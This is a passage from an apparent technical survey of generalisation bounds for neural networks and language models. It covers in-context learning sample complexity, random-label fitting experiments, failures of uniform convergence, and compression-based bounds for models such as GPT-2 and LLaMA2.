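The first expression does not depend on the dimension of the inputs or the tasks. For smooth functions of many variables, it falls faster with T than the rate for learning each task separately, although for α = 1 it does so only when d > 4. The labels in this setting are also noiseless, so each example is more informative.

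This requires more pretraining, since T² appears in the second expression. For a = 2, d = 1 and α = 1, reaching an error of 0.1 takes prompts of about 1,000 examples and about 3 billion tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a fixed number of tasks, the bound eventually gets worse as prompts get longer.

Shi and colleagues showed the benefit more directly in a small experiment. The tasks were quadratic polynomials in five variables, each with 21 coefficients. They pretrained one transformer on all such polynomials and another on a hidden two-dimensional family of them, then tested both on that family. The table gives the mean squared error, with ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the weights) as a baseline.

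| Examples in the prompt | Transformer, all quadratics | Transformer, hidden family | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.078 | 0.677 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 0.478 |
| 16 | 0.355 | 0.017 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.016 | 0.038 |

The transformer that had learned the family was more accurate with 4 examples than ridge regression was with 16. The transformer pretrained on all quadratics had no comparable advantage, and with 16 or 20 examples it was much less accurate than ridge regression.

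### What counts as one example

If a prompt contains 1,000 labelled examples, they all concern the same task, so they do not amount to 1,000 training examples. They are independent of one another given the task, but they provide no information about how other tasks behave.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Take a network with fixed weights and let it make m predictions on each of n tasks. Suppose that its average loss varies between tasks with variance 0.01, and that single losses vary around the task's average with variance 0.09, independently once the task is known. The overall average loss then has variance

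(0.01 + 0.09/m) / n

With n tasks, the variance is 0.1/n for one prediction per task and 0.019/n for ten, so making ten predictions per task reduces the variance about as much as using five times as many tasks. Even unlimited predictions per task are equivalent to only ten times as many tasks, because the variance never falls below 0.01/n. If all tasks were equally hard for the network, the variance between them would be zero, and each extra prediction would reduce the overall variance as much as a prediction on a new task.

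The bounds above therefore count independent prompts, as earlier bounds counted documents, and the theorems for pretraining use one prediction from each.

*Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) separates the average loss on the training tasks from the loss on new ones. Its bounds rely on algorithmic stability, meaning that changing one example in the prompt changes the prediction only slightly. On new tasks, the loss depended on the number and complexity of the training tasks but did not seem to depend on the size of the model. A parameter-counting bound grows with W, so it does not explain why larger models seemed to do no worse.

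### A few long strings or many short ones

Extra length brings diminishing returns in the variance calculation, but it can help far more when short sequences rarely contain the relevant event. Suppose a network reads random strings over a 15-letter alphabet and must report whether every letter has occurred. A string of 15 letters contains all of them about three times in a million. The probability is about 60 per cent at 50 letters and above 98 per cent at 100. Millions of 15-letter strings may therefore contain fewer positive examples than ten strings of 100 letters.

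Henry and colleagues (October 2026) turned this into the bound already mentioned for transformers that round every number to a finite set. Its assumptions are strict:

- The network uses softmax attention over earlier tokens only, without positional encodings or layer normalisation.
- The correct answers come from a transformer of the same kind that is no larger than the one in training.
- Training fits every string perfectly.
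- The n training strings are uniform draws from all strings of at most T letters, over an alphabet of S letters.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on uniform random strings of any maximum length from T upwards is then at most

(S/(S − 1)) · (P ln F + 3 ln(2/δ)) / (n · q)

F is the number of values the number format can represent. For ERM, P is on the order of the parameter count. As before, q is the probability that at least C of T independent draws succeed, where each draw succeeds with probability 1/S.

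The proof follows a machine that reads a string and records whether the trained network and the correct one have disagreed so far. Because of the rounding, the machine changes state at most C times and never returns to an earlier state. In any state it can leave, at least one of the S letters makes it leave, so each random letter does this with probability at least 1/S. After C changes it is in a state it cannot leave, so either the networks have already disagreed or they never will. The machine reaches such a state on at least a fraction q of strings of length T, so the error on longer strings is at most the error on training strings divided by q, up to a factor of S/(S − 1).

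In general, lengthening the strings from C to S · C letters raises q from S^(−C) to at least one half, so it cuts the number of strings that suffices by a factor of at least S^C/2. The earlier example of doubling the length is the case S = 2, C = 15.

The effect also holds for a fixed total amount of text. The table shows how a million letters can be divided when S = 2 and C = 15. The bound is inversely proportional to the last column.

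| Letters per string | Strings n | n · q |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 66,667 | 2 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 33,333 | 19,000 |
| 40 | 25,000 | 24,000 |
| 55 | 18,182 | 18,000 |
| 200 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Beyond about 40 letters, nearly every string is informative, and lengthening the strings only reduces how many there are. Henry and colleagues propose the length S · (C + ln C + √((ln C)² + 2C ln C)), which is 55 here, and prove that it is close to optimal when C is large. At C = 15, the bound at this length is about a third weaker than the bound at the best length. They also construct problems where the error is at least a constant times P/(n · q), so the trade-off is not always an artefact of the proof.

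The theorem's weak point is C. One of Henry and colleagues' two formulas for C is the number of ways to choose S items from rL + S, where r depends on the number format. Even if rL were only 20, this formula would give 231 for two letters and 30 million for ten. They also prove that any general bound on C must grow at least in proportion to F, and a 32-bit format has about four billion values. The theorem therefore predicts how length and number trade off but, as they acknowledge, gives no usable length for a real model.

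Local attention, where some heads see only the last v tokens, increases the bound on C by a factor of vL + 1 and lowers the probability of moving on from 1/S to S^(−(vL+1)). For two layers, two letters and a window of two tokens, that probability is 1/32 instead of 1/2.

Henry and colleagues tested the qualitative prediction on ordinary 32-bit transformers trained by gradient descent. The networks had to detect whether enough alternating blocks of two letters had occurred, whether every letter of an alphabet had occurred, or which letters had so far followed the current one. The researchers kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. When the training strings were longer, the networks needed far fewer of them, and often fewer letters in total.

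More complex targets required both longer strings and more of them, but the size of the trained network had little effect. The ERM bound does not predict this small effect, because its P grows with the size of the trained network. Henry and colleagues therefore also analysed a learner that draws random weights until a network fits all the data. Its P grows with the product of the two networks' widths instead of the square of the larger width. For a trained network with 12 layers of width 768 and a target with two layers of width 64, this lowers P from about 7.1 million to 700,000, ignoring constants. The experiments suggest that even this bound overstates the effect of the trained network's size.

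## How the bounds compare with trained networks

A bound that overstates the effect of network size may still be useful for a small network, but it can be vacuous for a large one. With a billion weights of 16 bits each, ln |H| is about 11 billion. The formula for finite classes then requires about 5.5 × 10¹¹ independent examples to guarantee that training loss is within 0.1 of expected loss, and four times as many to guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.1.

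T does not appear in this calculation, so the required number of inputs, 5.5 × 10¹¹, is the same for sentences and for books. At 1,000 tokens each, that many documents would contain more than 400 times as many tokens as Amber, a public training corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) reports that modern language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. At 200 weights per document, the billion-weight model has 5 million documents and a margin of about 33, although the loss cannot exceed 1. Theorists call a bound vacuous when it is no better than a value known without data, such as an error rate of 1 or a language model's loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

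### Networks that fit random labels

Experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a better proof of the same kind would not fix a vacuous bound. They gave each of the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 a random label from its ten classes, then trained standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The table shows results without weight decay or other explicit regularisation.

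| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Three hidden layers, fully connected | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% |

The networks trained on random labels classified about 10 per cent of new images correctly, which is chance. Networks also fitted training sets whose images were Gaussian noise. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

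A bound that holds for every data distribution must also hold when the labels are random. In that case, Small Inception has a training error of 0 and an expected error of 0.9. Any margin that depends only on the class of networks and on n must therefore be at least 0.9 at n = 50,000, even when the labels are true. Counting 16-bit weights gives a much larger margin of 13.5 for this network.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers. Like the memorising network in the retrieval task, it projects the inputs onto a line and fits a piecewise linear function through the projected points. About 102,000 weights are enough for 50,000 images of 28 × 28 colour pixels.

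With weight decay at its usual strength, Small Inception still fitted the random labels perfectly, although AlexNet no longer converged. Regularisation improved test accuracy on ImageNet with true labels, from 59.8 per cent without any regulariser to 67.2 per cent with weight decay alone and 77.8 per cent with weight decay, dropout and data augmentation together.

In response to these experiments, *The Randomness of Input Data Spaces is an A Priori Predictor* (2021) cites a finding by Arpit and colleagues that networks learn real data differently from random data. Norm-based bounds can reflect this difference, since the product of spectral norms was larger for networks trained on random labels. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that much simpler models behave the same way. For example, a degree-150 polynomial with heavier penalties on higher powers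 describes structured data reasonably well but can also fit pure noise exactly. Wilson argues that the ability to fit noise rules out only bounds that treat every function in the class alike.

### Networks for which uniform convergence fails

One way to tighten the bounds is to restrict the class to the networks that training produces. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed cases where bounds over even this smaller class do not explain why the networks generalise.

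The simplest case is a linear classifier. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A few input coordinates contain a weak signal that determines y, and the other D coordinates contain Gaussian noise with a total squared length of about 32. After one gradient step from zero weights, the weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the signal in a new input contributes 4y to the output and the noise contributes a random number with standard deviation 1, so the classifier is almost always right. On a training input, the noise also matches the copy of it stored in the weights, which adds about 32y, for a total of about 36y.

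Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example gives a sample exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric. The classifier's output on each reversed example is about 4y − 32y = −28y, so it gets every one wrong. Uniform convergence requires every learned classifier's loss on any typical sample, including the reversed one, to be close to its expected loss. Here the expected error is near 0 and the error on the reversed sample is 1, so the uniform margin is close to 1 although the classifier generalises almost perfectly.

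Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons that classified points as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or 1.1. They moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of these points wrong, yet its error on random test points fell as n grew.

They also measured how norm-based bounds change with n. For a five-layer network of width 1,024 trained on handwritten digits with a batch size of 1, test error fell as n^(−0.43). The product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the bounds that contain it grew as n^0.68. With larger batches, the bounds scaled better with n. A parameter-counting bound does not have this problem, because the parameter count W does not change with n, but it is vacuous for this network.

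Nagarajan and Kolter state that uniform convergence may still work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Their proof also concerns two-sided convergence, which requires training loss to be neither far above nor far below expected loss, but a guarantee only requires that it not be far below. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that their result does not contradict the classical theorems. Uniform convergence is necessary for learning a class under every distribution, but it can still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution.

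Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019, *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*) replied by applying uniform convergence to a surrogate for the learned classifier, for instance one without the fitted noise. The surrogate belongs to a class with a small uniform margin, and a separate argument bounds the difference in risk between it and the learned classifier. In the linear example, dropping the noise weights leaves a classifier with only a few weights that agrees with the original on nearly all new inputs.

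### Counting the bits of one network

The proof for finite classes divides the failure probability δ equally among all |H| networks, but an unequal division is just as valid. Before seeing the data, give each network f a share P(f), with all shares adding up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of δ · P(f). For a loss between 0 and M, the same proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all networks satisfy

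E(f) ≤ Eₙ(f) + M · √( (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The shares P(f) can come from a code fixed in advance. If the code describes f in k bits, and no codeword is the beginning of another, then P(f) = 2^(−k) is a valid choice and ln(1/P(f)) = k · ln 2. Counting bW bits is the special case where every network's description has the same length. If a better code describes a billion-weight network in a million bits, then k is one million, and the margin on 10 million documents is 0.19 for a loss between 0 and 1.

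This bound passes the random-label test. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the CIFAR-10 training images, and each requires a network with a different description. Most random labellings therefore need at least about 166,000 bits, which gives a margin of 1.07. True labels may need a much shorter description, and at 10,000 bits the margin would be 0.26. The bound can be small even for a large class of networks, as long as training returns one with a short description.

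In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object to explaining generalisation by the simplicity of a single network. They argue that classical theorems connect generalisation with the simplicity of a class, whereas newer accounts treat a property of one model, such as a low norm or a short description, as simplicity without such a theorem. The bound above answers part of this objection, because the networks with codes of at most k bits form a finite class. It does not explain why gradient descent on real data finds networks with short codes.

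### Values for language models

The loss of a language model has no upper limit, since the model can give the true next token a probability close to zero. The usual way to cap the loss is to mix the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing.

In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, using whole documents as examples. For GPT-2 small, a bound based on storing all 124 million weights was 70.76 bits per token, far above the 15.62 bits for random guessing. They therefore trained compressed versions from scratch, learning only a short vector of numbers that a fixed random matrix expanded into low-rank changes to the starting weights. This lowered the bound to 12.12 bits, but it raised the loss on held-out text from 4.35 to 10.53 bits, and the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text.

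Treating each token as an example allows much longer codes. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues used published models, storing the LLaMA2 weights in 2 bits each and compressing the resulting file. The table lists the values from both papers.

| Model | Weights | Examples counted | Bound, bits per token | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, compressed in training | 124 million | documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
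| GPT-2 type, compressed in training | 849 million | documents | 12.01 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 9 billion tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 | 774 million | 9 billion tokens | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2 | 7 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2 | 13 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.51 | 14.97 |
| LLaMA2 | 70 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The code length of the published models is still roughly proportional to W, the number of weights. At 2 bits per weight, the square root in the bound is 0.06 for 7 billion weights and 0.20 for 70 billion. The bound multiplies this by a loss range of at least 15 bits. The larger LLaMA2 models fit text better but have worse bounds.

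Finzi and colleagues reduced the cost of the code with a bound that takes the variance of the loss into account, as fast rates do. Let C be the code length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, and let S be the vocabulary size. The gap between the training loss and the bound is then

C · ln S + √(2C) + a loss-variance term + the loss from rounding the weights

Their worked example has 3 bits per weight and 20 tokens per weight, close to the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. With a vocabulary of 50,000, C is about 1/9, and the terms are 1.2, 0.5, 0.03 and 0.1 nats. These add up to a gap of 1.8 nats. Adding a training loss of about 2 gives a bound of 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for random guessing. They also evaluated the bound with 4-bit weights on Pythia, a family of models trained on a public corpus called the Pile. The bound fell along with the training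 loss as the models grew, but its two largest terms did not shrink. This is again a parameter-counting bound, with few bits per weight and with tokens as the examples.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) removed the parameter count by describing how to train the network instead of listing its weights. A student model generates candidate batches of text using a random number generator with a known seed. A teacher, trained on real data, selects one batch so that the selected text follows the teacher's distribution. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only its position in the list of candidates. Anyone with the starting weights, the seed and the recorded positions can repeat the training and recover the student exactly.

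A position takes many bits to record only where the teacher and student disagree. For models with 20 tokens per weight, the whole code took roughly 1 bit per weight, and larger models needed fewer bits per weight. By the formula above, going from 4 bits per weight to 1 reduces the two largest terms from about 2.0 to 0.6 nats. With the data fixed at 2 billion tokens, the bound and the test loss both improved as W increased. When Qiu and colleagues repeated the same 100 million tokens many times, the code kept growing, and the bound was best after about one pass.

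The guarantee covers the student but not the teacher, and computing it requires training both. The code length also includes the bits used to encode information that the student later forgets.

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers a fixed model whose prompt is optimised on labelled examples, so a bound can count possible prompts instead of networks. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 allow 50,000²⁰ prompts, or 216 nats. At a failure probability of 1 per cent, the margin is 0.11 for 10,000 examples but 1.05 for 100. When data are scarce, the bound therefore needs a prior that favours likely prompts.

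*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the logarithm of the number of ways to choose P active features from m possible ones by P · ln(em/P) nats. One step of its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to a single fixed function, which is valid only if the examples were not used in training the model. Those examples could instead be used as an ordinary test set, which doesn't require counting features.

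A test set generally gives much tighter estimates, because the network does not depend on the test examples and the margin for one fixed network is only about 0.014 at 10,000 examples. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) finds that even the best PAC-Bayes bounds, which extend the weighted bound to random choices of network, are significantly weaker than test-set estimates. The code-length bounds are useful mainly for studying why trained networks generalise.

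### The size that the target requires

Another line of work keeps the assumption of exact ERM and asks how many examples the target distribution requires. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, study networks with one hidden layer of m neurons and weights between −1 and 1. Inputs have d coordinates between 0 and 1 and one of two labels, and the learner minimises the logistic loss. Suppose that a network with m₀ ReLU neurons classifies every input correctly, with an output of size at least c. Then for any m above m₀, with probability at least 1 − δ, every minimiser of the training loss has an expected error of at most a constant times

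m₀/(c · m) + d · (m₀ + c) · √ln(4d) / (c√n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

Extra width never makes this bound worse. The Rademacher complexity of the class grows in proportion to m, but so do the outputs that training can reach, because a wide network can add up about m/m₀ copies of the small one. The logistic loss falls as correct outputs grow, so a minimiser has to classify almost all training examples with a margin proportional to m. The bound depends on complexity divided by margin, so the width cancels.

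With d = m₀ = 10, c = 1 and a target error of 0.1, the second term requires about 4.5 million examples, ignoring constants, whether the network has 100 hidden neurons or 100,000. Parameter counting at the slow rate would require about 120 million examples for the wider network, even without the logarithm in that bound.

Yu and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For every m₀, there is a distribution that some ReLU network with m₀ neurons classifies perfectly, but on which ERM can fail unless n is at least of order d · m₀, which is roughly the parameter count of the smallest adequate network. The bound does not depend on the size of the trained network. They write in the introduction that any minimiser generalises poorly with fewer examples, but their theorem proves only that some minimiser does. The upper bound grows with the square of d · m₀, so a gap remains between the two.

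The size of the smallest network that can fit the data depends on the activation function. In one example, 1,000 points lie along a diagonal line with alternating labels. A ReLU network needs at least 500 hidden neurons to label them all correctly, and with 100 examples some minimiser labels at most 70 per cent of the points correctly. A single neuron that computes sin(πx) can label them all. With at least two such neurons, 31 examples are enough for every minimiser to label all the points correctly, with probability 99 per cent. The sine's infinite VC dimension does not prevent this, because the weights cannot exceed 1.

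ERM can also fail because the network is too small, even when some network of that size is accurate. Yu and colleagues construct a distribution with outliers where some network of a given width is right 99 per cent of the time. With plenty of data, every minimiser at that width is right at most 60 per cent of the time, because fitting the outliers lowers its accuracy. This is consistent with uniform convergence, which guarantees a small excess logistic loss but not a small excess error rate.

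### What training finds

In practice, training stops well before it reaches an exact minimum. Yu and colleagues extend their theorem to networks whose training loss is at most q times the minimum, which multiplies the first term of the bound by q. They describe this condition as much easier to satisfy, but the minimum can be extremely small. With m = 1,100 and m₀ = 10, a hundred copies of the small network reach a loss of about e^(−100), or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If training stops at a loss of 0.01, q is at least about 10⁴¹ and the bound is vacuous.

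The choice of loss also matters. With the squared loss, if the network is wide enough, some minimisers have at most 50% accuracy on a suitable distribution. The squared loss reaches its minimum at finite outputs, so width no longer forces a large margin. A guarantee for wide networks trained with this loss must therefore depend on which minimiser the algorithm selects.

For linear models, gradient descent from zero converges to the smallest-norm solution that fits the data. Zhang and colleagues used this solution on handwritten digits, without any penalty, and got a test error of 1.2 per cent. Preprocessing the images with wavelets halved the error to 0.6 per cent, but the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. Small norm can explain why one solution beats others on the same features, but it did not predict which features would work better.

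Code-length bounds hold for whatever network training returns, so they do not need a theory of optimisation. They include the training loss that network reached, so poor optimisation makes the loss term in the bound larger.

### When the test data differ

None of these results guarantees a low error if the data change after training. If 1 per cent of the training images show night scenes, a network with an expected error of 2 per cent may be wrong on every night scene. Its error would then be about 50 per cent on data where half the images are night scenes.

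The token-level bounds also apply only to the training contexts, since they resample just the next token. Lotfi and colleagues argue in the 2024 paper that the bounds are still informative because many contexts allow a wide range of next tokens, so a model cannot do well on resampled tokens merely by memorising the original ones. An approximation of the quantity they bound also had a 97.9 per cent correlation with accuracy on other tasks, across GPT-2 models of 117 million to 1.5 billion weights. But larger GPT-2 models do better on almost every task, so the correlation across a few sizes is weak evidence about new contexts.

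Finzi and colleagues acknowledge the same gap, and add that next-token loss on natural text may matter less than the quality of what a model generates. A model generating text conditions on its own earlier output, so its contexts no longer come from the training distribution. Conversely, fine-tuning the LLaMA2 chat models for dialogue worsened their bounds on ordinary text, although modelling ordinary text is not their intended use.
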